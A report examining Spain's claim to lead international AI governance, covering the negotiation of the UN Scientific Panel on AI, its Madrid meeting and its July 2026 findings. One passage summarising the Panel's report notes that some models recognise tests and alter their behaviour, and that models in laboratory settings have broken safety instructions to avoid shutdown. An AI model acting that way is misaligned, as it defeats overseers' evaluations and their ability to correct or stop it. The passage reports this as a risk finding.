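# Spain's bid to lead international AI governance by hosting the UN scientific panel on AI

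## What the UN's AI panel is and what Spain claims

On 22 April 2026, experts from around the world gathered in the lower house of Spain's parliament in Madrid for a meeting of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a new United Nations body that assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, opened the meeting, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, took part by video. According to *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026), an account of the day from the prime minister's office, La Moncloa, Sánchez said Spain did not want to be an onlooker in the governance of AI and wanted "to participate in designing its architecture".

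The UN has so far created institutions that study and discuss AI but do not make rules. This limits the credit any country can claim for helping to set them up.

### Forty experts and a yearly report

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the Panel on 26 August 2025. The Panel's main duty under the Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is to publish a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. Its members synthesise existing research. They can tell governments how strong the evidence is that AI displaces workers, for instance, but cannot tell them which labour law to pass. They may also write shorter briefs on single themes, set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, and their co-chairs may update the Assembly up to twice a year. The mandate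 excludes military uses of AI.

Anyone could apply to join the panel between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Guterres picked 40 of them. He had to balance regions and sexes, choose no more than two people of the same nationality or employer, and exclude UN employees. The Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. The panel has 19 women and 21 men. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists people from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

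Spain has one member on the Panel, as do 33 other countries. He is Román Orús, a physicist who co-founded the company Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer. All members sit in a personal capacity, so Orús takes no instructions from the Spanish government, and his seat gives it no say over what the Panel writes.

The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The Assembly required them to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a computer scientist who received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who received the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

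People often compare the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, but the differences matter more than the similarities. Tony Oweke describes them in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the IPCC, governments help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, and each round of assessment takes six to seven years. The AI Panel reports every year, and neither governments nor the UN approve its findings. This makes it faster and freer, but outside scientists have much less time to check drafts, and governments have less reason to treat the findings as their own.

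The Assembly also did not specify how the Panel should select evidence, review drafts or settle disagreements, so the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out the procedure themselves. It provided no new money, but asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions in public. According to Oweke, member states did not want to hand the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) and preferred to draw on the wider UN system. In practice, ODET and its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinate the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. An offer to host a meeting is more useful to a body without its own budget, which partly explains how Spain, with a single member on the Panel, could become so visible around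 it.

The Panel's independence from governments is easier to show than its independence from the AI industry. Oweke counts four members out of 40 whose main job is at a large American technology company, and the membership list includes people at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. In September 2026, Nafeez Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies the Panel assessed. The founding resolution requires candidates and members to disclose such interests but does not bar people who have them.

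### The Compact, the Panel and the Dialogue

In 2023 Guterres convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI, whose final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a worldwide forum for governments. In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the broader Pact for the Future, and so committed themselves to creating both bodies. The ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica then steered a further negotiation over what the bodies would do and how, which led to the resolution of August 2025.

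The forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue). It meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, and brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Assembly gave it a long agenda:

- the safety and trustworthiness of AI systems
- the gap in skills and computing power between rich and poor countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural and linguistic effects of AI
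- the compatibility of different countries' approaches to governing it
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Each year two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary of the discussions. The Global Dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce anything.

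Through the Compact, states agreed that they wanted shared evidence and a place to talk. The Panel gathers the evidence and presents it at the Global Dialogue, so that a ministry with no AI scientists starts from the same assessment as a ministry with hundreds. Governments then decide what to do with that assessment.

The co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, must consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These consultations are the closest step in the design to a negotiated agreement between states on the substance of AI policy, though they would produce shared priorities, not binding rules. The co-chairs' text will feed into a high-level review of the Compact, planned for later in 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Global Dialogue continue. The Panel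 could therefore lose its mandate, or get a different one, more than a year before its members' terms end.

### Which meeting came first

The Panel had already met before the Madrid meeting, which La Moncloa's text calls its "first meeting". Digital Watch's *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks* reported that the members held their inaugural meeting on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Ressa, and that Guterres told them they were "in a race against time". La Moncloa's text also misdates the adoption of the Compact to 2014 instead of 2024.

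Spain hosted the first face-to-face meeting of the Panel's members. Shortly before the Madrid meeting, Lennon and Mohamed wrote in *Putting humans at the centre*, for UN News, that the Panel was preparing for its "inaugural in-person summit". The home page of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also captions the group photograph from Madrid as the first in-person meeting. The Council on Foreign Relations captions a photograph of Guterres at the earlier meeting with New York as the place, which could suggest that the members had travelled there. Most likely Guterres spoke from New York while members followed on screens; Oweke notes that they meet mainly online. Spain had offered to host the in-person meeting in February, when the Assembly appointed the members, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific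 Panel*.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22 September 2024 | UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly creates the Panel and the Global Dialogue |
| 25 September 2025 | The UN launches the Global Dialogue in New York and opens the call for Panel candidates |
| February 2026 | The General Assembly appoints the 40 members |
| 3 March 2026 | The Panel meets for the first time and elects its co-chairs |
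| 22 April 2026 | Sánchez opens the Panel's first in-person meeting, in Madrid |
| 1 July 2026 | The Panel publishes its preliminary report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The first Global Dialogue takes place in Geneva |
| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue due in New York, with the Panel's next report |
| Later in 2027 | Review of the Compact due at the General Assembly |
| 11 February 2029 | The members' terms end |

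The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* only seventeen weeks after its inaugural meeting and ten weeks after Madrid. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. In its press release, the panel (2026) presented the report as initial work and promised a first comprehensive report for 2027.

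### The Spanish government and its claim

Three politicians speak for Spain in this report. Sánchez, a Socialist, has been prime minister since 2018. Official translations call him "President" because his Spanish title is President of the Government. José Manuel Albares, the foreign minister, is responsible for Spain's diplomacy at the UN. Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation and the civil service, handles AI policy at home. Both ministers attended the opening in Madrid.

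All three now belong to a caretaker government. Sánchez lost the general election of 29 November 2026 to the conservative Popular Party (PP) and the far-right party Vox, and will stay on only until a successor takes office (Naishadham and Wilson, 2026, *Conservative and far-right parties win Spain’s national election, defeating Sánchez*). The PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, is negotiating a coalition with Vox. He hopes to agree a programme before the new parliament convenes on 23 December and has ruled out a vote to install him as prime minister before 6 January 2027 (Gil Grande, 2026, *Feijóo apuesta por una coalición "bien fundamentada" y "estable" con Vox*). Spain's claim to leadership on AI therefore comes from an outgoing government, although some of what that government built, such as the Panel itself, does not depend on who governs in Madrid.

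The size of the claim varies with the speaker and the occasion. In Madrid, Sánchez spoke of participating in the design. He said that Spain did not want to join the AI race and wished to contribute "humbly" to a responsible and humanist AI. Later in the speech he said that "we must be leading actors through cooperation", but it is hard to tell whether "we" meant Spain or all the governments that work through the UN. López has been less reserved. The Objective's *Óscar López defiende una «tercera vía digital» entre Europa e Iberoamérica* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he called for a "global and humanist" governance of AI and for a "third digital way" between Europe and Latin America. A month later, in the run-up to the election, he said that Spain was a pioneer in regulating both AI and data centres, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno espera aprobar "en breve" y antes del 29N*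 (2026).

The modest version of Spain's claim is that it helped design the Panel and the Global Dialogue, which UN records and people who were in the negotiations can confirm or refute. The ambitious version, that Spain leads in writing the world's AI rules, is much harder to show because neither body writes rules. It would require evidence that other countries have copied Spanish law, or that governments have accepted texts on the substance of AI policy that Spain drafted or pushed through.

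The government bases its case on six things. The first is the negotiation of the founding resolution, where Spain's ambassador served as co-facilitator, one of two diplomats who draft a UN text and steer member states to agreement on it. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) called the two ambassadors' leadership "key" to the consensus. The second is hosting the Panel's members in Madrid, and the third is the public argument Sánchez made there for common rules and against leaving AI to a handful of companies. Fourth, Spain pays for the AI Governance for Humanity Lab, a UN laboratory in Valencia run by ODET. Fifth, it has been building a coalition of countries around the protection of children. The sixth is Spain's record at home and in the European Union. Sánchez reminded his audience in Madrid that the EU had established its common framework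 for AI, now the EU AI Act, under a Spanish presidency. At home, Spain has its own state agency to supervise AI, AESIA, and in 2026 the government drafted an organic law to fit the European rules into Spanish law.

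## How Spain and Costa Rica negotiated the panel's founding resolution

Before Spain's diplomats became involved with the Panel, Carme Artigas, Spain's former secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, co-chaired Guterres's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres told the Panel's members that the body's recommendations had included "the creation of this very Panel". Sánchez received Artigas at La Moncloa to discuss the body's work and afterwards stressed the need for a worldwide dialogue on safe and reliable AI, El Cronista reported.

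Artigas can take some credit for that, but Spain's government much less, because the advisory body answered to Guterres and she sat on it as an expert, not as a Spanish delegate. The Global Digital Compact had already settled that the Panel would exist, so the diplomats who negotiated the founding resolution had to agree on its size, its powers and who would choose its members.

### Two ambassadors with the pen

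In November 2024 Philémon Yang, then president of the General Assembly, chose ambassadors Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain, a former industry minister under Sánchez, and Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica as co-facilitators of those talks. The UN often pairs a developed country with a developing one in this role. They chaired the first consultation on 17 January 2025. The same day, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025) announced that the two countries "will lead these negotiations".

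Co-facilitators write every draft. They consult governments, circulate a text, collect the changes that delegations request in meetings called readings, and write the next version. The timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists five readings of the first full draft, known as the zero draft, and three of the next version. In Envoy's *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?*, Gómez said the consultations also included large technology companies, which he said agreed on the need for governance. The magazine reported that 123 member states took part, along with companies including Google and Microsoft.

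The co-facilitators have the most influence where governments disagree. In a letter of 4 June 2025, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) said they had based the second revision on member states' edits and on "bridging proposals", compromises meant to close the remaining gaps. Whoever writes such a proposal decides which options remain in the next round and which delegation has to argue for a change.

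The co-facilitators also decide when to end negotiations, usually through a silence procedure. They circulate a text with a deadline, and it counts as agreed unless a government objects in time. On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández sent the fourth revision to every UN mission as the "final draft" and gave them until 1 p.m. the next day to object.

The July text was revised again. The blog *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025) reproduces the UN's list of documents, which includes a fifth revision dated 1 August, and the resolution that the Assembly adopted differs from the July text in three important places. Most likely at least one government objected before the deadline. Co-facilitators can propose a compromise and press for a decision, but any delegation can reopen the text, and a clause that served only Spain would have needed the consent of every other delegation.

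### The dispute over who picks the experts

The hardest question was how much influence governments should have over the scientists. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a modest way for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries "fervently opposed" any opening for government influence. Both sides agreed that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies.

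The developing countries negotiated as the Group of 77 and China (G77), Oweke's former bloc. Its February *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) set out a design close to that of the UN's climate panel. Government representatives would form a plenary, member states would elect the leadership, and independent scientists would staff the working groups.

The co-facilitators' first outline was the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February. It provided for independent experts, open nominations and a committee to oversee the selection. Two weeks later the G77 replied that it "strongly rejects" such a committee.

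Over the next three months the co-facilitators tried three more designs:

- **19 March, zero draft:** The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 to run the work, and the Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40 to contribute to it.
- **15 May, first revision:** A single panel of 40 replaced the two committees. An Independent Appointment Committee would choose the members. Governments would nominate and elect half of that committee, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half.
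- **4 June, second revision:** The appointment committee disappeared. The Secretary-General would draw up a list of 40 names, and the Assembly would appoint them.

CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes another addition in the May version, a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. This was the closest any draft came to the government plenary the G77 wanted, but the proposal stayed in the text for less than three weeks.

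The June version pleased few people. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published a week before the next draft, the human rights group Global Partners Digital, which had liked the appointment committee, called its removal part of a "clear regression" towards control by states. The group also reported that the G77 would not support the text, for nearly the opposite reason. The bloc wanted member states to have the primary role, and it wanted institutions that would help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws.

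That draft, the UN General Assembly's third revision, dated 24 June, moved closer to the G77's position but did not restore the plenary. It added a paragraph on helping developing countries build AI skills and capacity, raised the number of updates the Panel gives the Assembly from one a year to as many as two, and for the first time limited the Panel to two members of any one nationality.

In July the co-facilitators changed the selection rules again. Their fourth revision of the draft before the UN General Assembly replaced the limit per nationality with a limit per affiliation, meaning an employer or institution, and dropped the instruction to consider candidates nominated by member states. One country could then have held many seats if its experts had different affiliations. The adopted resolution has both limits and gives "due consideration" to government nominations. At the adoption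 the G77 said it had insisted on a meaningful part in nominations, among other points, so the restored wording on nominations was probably a condition of its agreement.

Under the final resolution, a government can nominate candidates but cannot appoint anyone to the Panel. The Secretary-General proposes all 40 members, which gives him more power over the membership than the zero draft would have, since it let him pick only 20 of 60.

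### From the first draft to the adopted text

The zero draft had 23 operative clauses, the numbered paragraphs that take decisions, while the resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted has 12. The draft's clauses survive in comments by the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business (ICC, 2025).

| Point | Zero draft, 19 March 2025 | Adopted resolution, 26 August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
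| Size | Two committees, of 20 and 40 members | One panel of 40 |
| Who picks members | Secretary-General appoints 20; Assembly elects 40 | Secretary-General recommends all 40; Assembly appoints them |
| National balance | Equal shares of the 40 elected seats for the UN's regional groups | No more than two members per nationality or affiliation |
| Chairs | Secretary-General appoints them | Members elect them |
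| Military AI | No exclusion in the operative clauses | Excluded |
| Policy advice | No rule | Reports must be "non-prescriptive" |
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates disclose them when nominated | Candidates disclose them when nominated, and members throughout their term |
| Secretariat | Names ODET, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO | Names only a working group of UN agencies |

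Most changes simplified the Panel and narrowed its mandate. The exclusion of military AI grew stricter with each version. The preamble of the UN General Assembly's second revision only described the Compact as an agreement for the non-military domain. The third revision applied the restriction to the resolution itself, and the fourth extended it to everything the Panel and the Global Dialogue do. Global Partners Digital warned that this could leave out many systems with both civilian and military uses, even though they can affect human rights.

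The Panel also lost any role in producing new research. The February outline would have let it start "targeted research" on gaps in countries' capacity, and the G77 wanted it to commission studies. ICC, a business lobby, asked for a clear statement that the Panel would only collect and distil existing knowledge. The final text limits the Panel to "existing research", as ICC wanted, but no document shows that ICC's lobbying caused the change.

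The zero draft made disclosure of conflicts of interest compulsory. The second revision only encouraged it, but extended the definition to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. From the third revision on, disclosure was compulsory again and continued after appointment, but the text no longer mentioned potential or perceived conflicts. The adopted resolution assigns nobody to check the declarations, does not require them to be published and has no rule for when a member should step back from a topic. It does require donors' contributions to be public.

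Outside groups had taken firmer positions on industry. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. ICC argued that much of the expertise was in companies and that the Panel needed their scientists. The resolution sets no quota for industry and does not ban it. Its limit of two people per affiliation keeps a single company from filling the Panel but does not limit industry's total share.

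Three of the drafts that Spain's ambassador co-wrote would have taken governments closer to agreed international principles than the adopted resolution does, which matters for Spain's claim to lead international AI governance. Under the first revision, the Global Dialogue's co-chairs would have consulted on a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt in the years when the Dialogue met in New York. The second revision reduced this to a chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact. The third provided for a separate Assembly resolution, and the fourth for a negotiated declaration that companies and civil society groups could also endorse. The adopted text provides only for consultations to reach "common understandings". The G77 had wanted policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks, while ICC had preferred non-binding results so that the meetings would not turn into negotiations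 over wording.

Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a "vague" resolution out of political expediency. The vagueness is a real drawback, though a longer text might well have failed. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, and both the G77 and the European Union welcomed it, according to the United Nations' account of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The EU said it had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. The consensus held until February 2026, when the United States asked for a vote on the Panel's members.

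### How much of the resolution is Spain's

Other governments partly support Spain's account of its role. The European Union (2025) thanked Spain and Costa Rica for their "leadership in steering the process", and the G77 praised both ambassadors' "steady guidance". Delegations nearly always thank the people who chair a negotiation, so this is weak evidence of exceptional skill. The better evidence is that the co-facilitators turned an outline into a text that no delegation openly opposed in six months, even though two camps disagreed about the basic design.

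Costa Rica has an equal claim to that achievement. Both ambassadors signed the letters that accompanied the drafts, and the letters don't show which mission did what. The G77 also singled out Kenya, which negotiated on its behalf, for its "instrumental" work. The bloc's demands are easier to trace from its statements into the resolution than anything from Spain, most clearly in the paragraph on capacity-building. The G77 had also asked for full transparency about funding, and the rule on public contributions followed.

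The negotiations had mixed results for the UN Secretariat. Guterres started the process by convening the advisory body, and his office gained the power to propose the Panel's members. The zero draft named his digital office, ODET, first among the bodies that would support the Panel, but the adopted text does not name it. Oweke writes that UN agencies lobbied governments during such talks to strengthen their own mandates, which helps to explain why member states limited the UN's role to logistics and administration.

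When Spanish ministers describe the negotiation, they usually mention Costa Rica but then draw a conclusion about Spain alone. In February 2026, the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *El español Román Orús, designado por Naciones Unidas miembro del Panel Científico* (2026) correctly credited both countries with the process, but also presented Orús's appointment as consolidating Spain's leadership in global AI governance. Sánchez went further in September 2025, calling the text the first international resolution on global AI governance to rest on consensus, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He was wrong, because the Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024, one proposed by the United States in March and one by China in July. The founding resolution cites both in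 its opening lines. It would have been safer to call it the first to set up UN bodies for AI governance.

No clause in the published drafts can be traced to Spain, partly because the drafts do not show who asked for what. A co-facilitator who openly promoted his own government's wishes would also soon lose the trust of the other delegations. Because the EU spoke for its members, including Spain, a Spanish preference could have entered the talks as a European one.

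The clause in the zero draft that best suited Spain invited member states to offer to host future meetings of the Global Dialogue. The G77 had already objected to a forum that moved every year, because this would make it harder for poorer countries to attend. The adopted resolution dropped the invitation and alternates the meetings between Geneva and New York. It does not specify where the Panel's members should meet, and a month after the adoption, Sánchez offered to host them in Spain.

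## The Madrid meeting of April 2026 and what came of it

On 25 September 2025, at the launch of the Global Dialogue in New York, Sánchez proposed that Spain host the Panel's first meeting, or "primer encuentro". The UN opened its call for candidates the same day, so none of the Panel's 40 members had yet been chosen. In his speech, *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez* (2025), he made the offer after listing what Spain had already done for the UN's work on AI. It had co-facilitated the resolution with Costa Rica, contributed €3 million and backed Valencia as the site of a UN laboratory.

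The offer suited a body without its own budget, and it did not reopen any of the disputes that Spain's ambassador had just helped to settle.

On 19 February 2026, a week after the members' terms began, Sánchez repeated the offer in New Delhi at the AI Impact Summit, a gathering of political leaders and technology companies hosted by India. According to The Diplomat in Spain's *Sánchez calls in New Delhi for "an inclusive global framework for AI governance"* (2026), he said that Spain was "eager to host a meeting of this panel in the coming months". He also pointed out that Spain had hosted the third REAIM summit, a conference on military AI, a subject outside the Panel's mandate. His own office, La Moncloa, was more definite, writing in *Pedro Sánchez* (2026) that the Panel's first meeting "will be hosted by Spain". The UN may have accepted by then, since the members arrived in Madrid only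 nine weeks later.

Spain ended up hosting the Panel's first in-person meeting, which probably mattered more for the Panel's work than the session of 3 March. The UN described the March session as a "virtual first meeting" in its heading for Guterres's remarks that day (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

### The opening in the Constitutional Room

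The meeting opened on 22 April in the Constitutional Room of the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of parliament. In *Speech by the President of the Government of Spain*, Sánchez (2026) said the government had chosen Congress because it stood at the heart of national sovereignty and because he wanted legislatures, companies and scientists to work on AI together.

Francina Armengol, the Speaker of the lower house, hosted the event. She spoke before Sánchez, as did a representative of the University of Santiago de Compostela and a "María", presumably Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair. Guterres joined by video link. Sánchez said in his speech, with some regret, that the meeting would probably not make the headlines that day or the next.

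The public part of the meeting more or less ended there. The accounts from the Spanish government, the UN and the Panel's co-chairs include no agenda for the working sessions, no minutes and no list of the members who travelled. They do not show whether any Spanish official stayed in the room after the speeches, or who paid for flights, hotels and staff. Sánchez's €3 million was a general contribution to the UN's work on AI, and he did not say in New York how much of it, if any, would go towards the meeting.

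Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because scientists negotiating a common text need to be able to change their minds in private. Ressa later said that the Panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings and see its documents. This need for privacy does not extend to the cost of the meeting, because publishing it would not expose anyone's scientific views.

### What the members settled in Madrid

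Most of what is publicly known about the working sessions comes from Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, who described them to the General Assembly on 19 June. In an automatic transcript of that session, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), he calls the Madrid meeting a "retreat" and "an unequivocal success". He credited it with three results.

The members agreed on the structure and scope of their first report, and what to leave out was among their most important decisions. They had ten weeks until publication, and Bengio said they needed to agree quickly.

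They also set up a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each of the Panel's seven working groups. It made urgent decisions about the text, kept the working groups informed of each other's progress and made sure no task was missed. It met weekly, and any member could attend.

Finally, the members discussed what would happen if one of them disagreed so strongly with a conclusion that it held up the whole report. They created a sign-off procedure that let each member read the full text at the end of the drafting and approve or reject it. The report would state any rejection at the end, but nobody rejected the text. Under this procedure no single member can veto a finding, so a government that had won over one scientist could at most have obtained a published dissent.

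The working groups did the rest online. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule but had no more say than the other members. Everyone could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. Most members had two or three meetings a week, on top of their ordinary jobs.

The Panel would probably have managed without the Madrid meeting, since it had already elected its co-chairs online and wrote most of the report that way. But Bengio's account of the meeting is specific enough to be credible. He named decisions that came out of it, and he asked governments to pay for more such retreats, which he called "vital". He had some reason to flatter a sponsor, yet he mentioned Madrid several times without thanking the Spanish government.

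### Dinner at IE Tower

Panel members also met Spanish academics at a working dinner hosted by IE University, a private university in Madrid, at IE Tower, its campus in the north of the city. According to the university, the dinner took place alongside the Panel's meeting. The rector, Manuel Muñiz, gave a welcome speech, and the faculty then questioned the members about risk assessment, public trust, innovation and the long-term effects of AI on society.

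Muñiz called the governance of AI "one of the defining challenges of the international system in the decades ahead". He argued that scientific knowledge, public policy and education had to be aligned for AI to strengthen open societies. Amandeep Singh Gill, the head of ODET, thanked the university for providing a forum and said that the Panel's work benefited from "exactly this kind of exchange".

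All of this comes from IE University, which had an obvious interest in the event because it could present itself as a neutral place where scientists and policymakers meet. It obtained a quotation from a senior UN official to support that. Neither of its two published accounts gives the date of the dinner, names the members who came or reports any of their answers. The second inflates the occasion by following its description of the visit to IE Tower with "This was the first in-person meeting of the Panel", so a reader could easily mistake the dinner for the meeting. Both accounts also date the Panel's creation to February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed its members, instead of August 2025.

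A dinner with professors is a normal part of such a visit and is unlikely to have changed the report, but it shows how the benefits of hosting spread beyond the government. With the members already in Madrid, professors at a Spanish university could spend an evening with some of them at little cost, while a university in Nairobi or Lima would have had to fly them in.

### The briefing of 19 June

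Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, convened the June briefing so that governments could question the co-chairs before the report came out. It lasted more than two and a half hours. Ressa told the delegates that agreement across national lines had been "remarkably easy" on most issues. But she added that when 40 scientists have to agree, they "build toward the center", so the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

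Many governments wanted more than an assessment. The G77 asked for "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped for practical ones, but India warned the Panel to stay out of policy. Bengio answered that the Panel makes no recommendations, because making them would politicise it very quickly. But a few minutes later Ressa said "we recommend, but you must create and implement policies".

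The European Union asked how the Panel handled conflicts of interest, given that many members have ties to large technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa replied that close attention from governments and companies was healthy, and distinguished it from interference. She did not say whether anyone had tried to interfere. The Panel guarded against interference through continuing disclosure of interests, confidentiality arrangements, clearly limited roles for support staff and the restrictions on access.

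The transcript does not list Spain among that day's speakers. The EU spoke for all its members, but seven of them, including France, Italy and Estonia, also made their own statements. Costa Rica mentioned Spain when it recalled that the two countries had co-facilitated the resolution. Spain's government wanted to be seen as the Panel's leading supporter, but it missed this easy opportunity eight weeks after hosting the Panel.

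### What the Panel reported in July

Guterres presented the preliminary report in New York on 1 July, with Bengio and Ressa joining by video (UN Transcripts). He told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Gill described the findings as "independently verified" in the press release from the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That is too strong, because the Panel reviews and weighs published research but does not run its own tests.

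The central warning in the report by the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Panel bases this partly on how quickly those capabilities are improving. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. According to one study the Panel cited, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months.

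The other set concerns testing. AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose most of the data that government experts receive. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and could then perform differently than in normal use. In the laboratory, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel concluded that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions.

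The Panel also documented how few actors build advanced AI. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies developed 91% of them. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and all other countries combined 10%. In the Panel's view, access to the finished products does not solve this problem, because a country that relies on foreign models and cloud services can use AI widely and still have no practical control over its standards or safeguards.

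The evidence on how AI affects people was more mixed. In occupations exposed to AI, employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel took this as evidence that institutions shape the outcome. It also reported that AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children was circulating more widely, and it linked chatbots that reinforce users' false beliefs to severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal. Among the benefits, AI had helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that causes blindness in diabetics. The screening worked because a care network already existed to treat those who needed it.

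The most awkward finding for governments is what the Panel called the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to regulate well, but by the time studies of a new system are finished, companies have already deployed it widely and may have replaced it. The Panel counted dozens of governance instruments already in use and found that people rarely measure whether these instruments work. It also cited UN figures that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

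The Panel presented all this as a broad consensus among its members, who did not have to endorse every point. It will follow up with thematic briefs, and Ressa mentioned child safety, the environment and how well governance instruments work as possible subjects. By September, Ahmed's reporting on the Panel's donors had also raised questions about its funding.

### Whether hosting left a mark on the report

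The report appears to support Sánchez. He had complained in Madrid that a handful of companies and one country controlled AI, and ten weeks later the Panel published figures to that effect. Several of his other themes also appear in the report.

| Sánchez's theme in Madrid | The Panel's finding in July | Other likely origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few American companies control AI | A handful of firms and countries hold the computing power, data and talent | Public data; also a concern of the G77, Russia and Morocco |
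| Europe has only 5% of computing power | Countries other than the United States and China share 10% | Public estimates of the largest AI clusters |
| Models behave differently when observed | Some models recognise tests and can alter their results | Published safety research |
| Social networks have harmed democracy | AI can erode the shared reality that public debate needs | Ressa's long-standing work as a journalist |
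| The world needs common rules | Rules differ widely between countries, with little coordination | The Global Digital Compact |

Every overlap in the table can be explained without Spanish influence on the Panel. Sánchez gave the American share of computing power as 74% and the Panel gave 75%, most likely because his speechwriters and the scientists used the same kind of public estimates. Sánchez credited "María" with describing social networks as a "failed State", so the influence there ran the other way. He took the 5% figure for Europe from the Santiago representative who had spoken before him.

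Some members had also settled on priorities before they arrived. Menna El-Assady, an Egyptian member who teaches at ETH Zurich, told Lennon and Mohamed shortly before the meeting that AI models needed to incorporate more languages and cultures. She also called for public digital infrastructure so that anyone who wanted to develop AI would have the resources. Both concerns feature prominently in the July report and are closer to the G77's demands than to Spain's.

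If the report reflects the agenda of any group of governments, it is that of the developing countries. Three of the eight headings under which the Panel summarised its evidence cover the uneven spread of AI across countries and languages, the divide in the capacity to influence its development, and the local conditions that make it useful. Ressa said that members from the global South had pushed for more attention to opportunities. They had influence because they were on the Panel, and hosting a meeting does not give a country a place on it.

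The report also complicates Sánchez's picture of Europe as a victim of "silent colonialism". The Panel listed ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, among the companies with at least 80% of the world market at one step of the AI supply chain. American chip designers therefore depend on a European company, even though Europe depends on American models and cloud services. The Panel would probably have left ASML out if it had been repeating its host's argument.

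Spain's influence is hardest to assess on child protection, where it was at most one of many advocates. Spain has since made the subject the centre of a diplomatic coalition, and the Panel included child safety in one of its seven working groups. But the EU suggested a brief on children and AI at the June meeting, Luxembourg asked about the subject, and France pointed to a recent G7 statement on it. Ressa also said that several members work on child safety.

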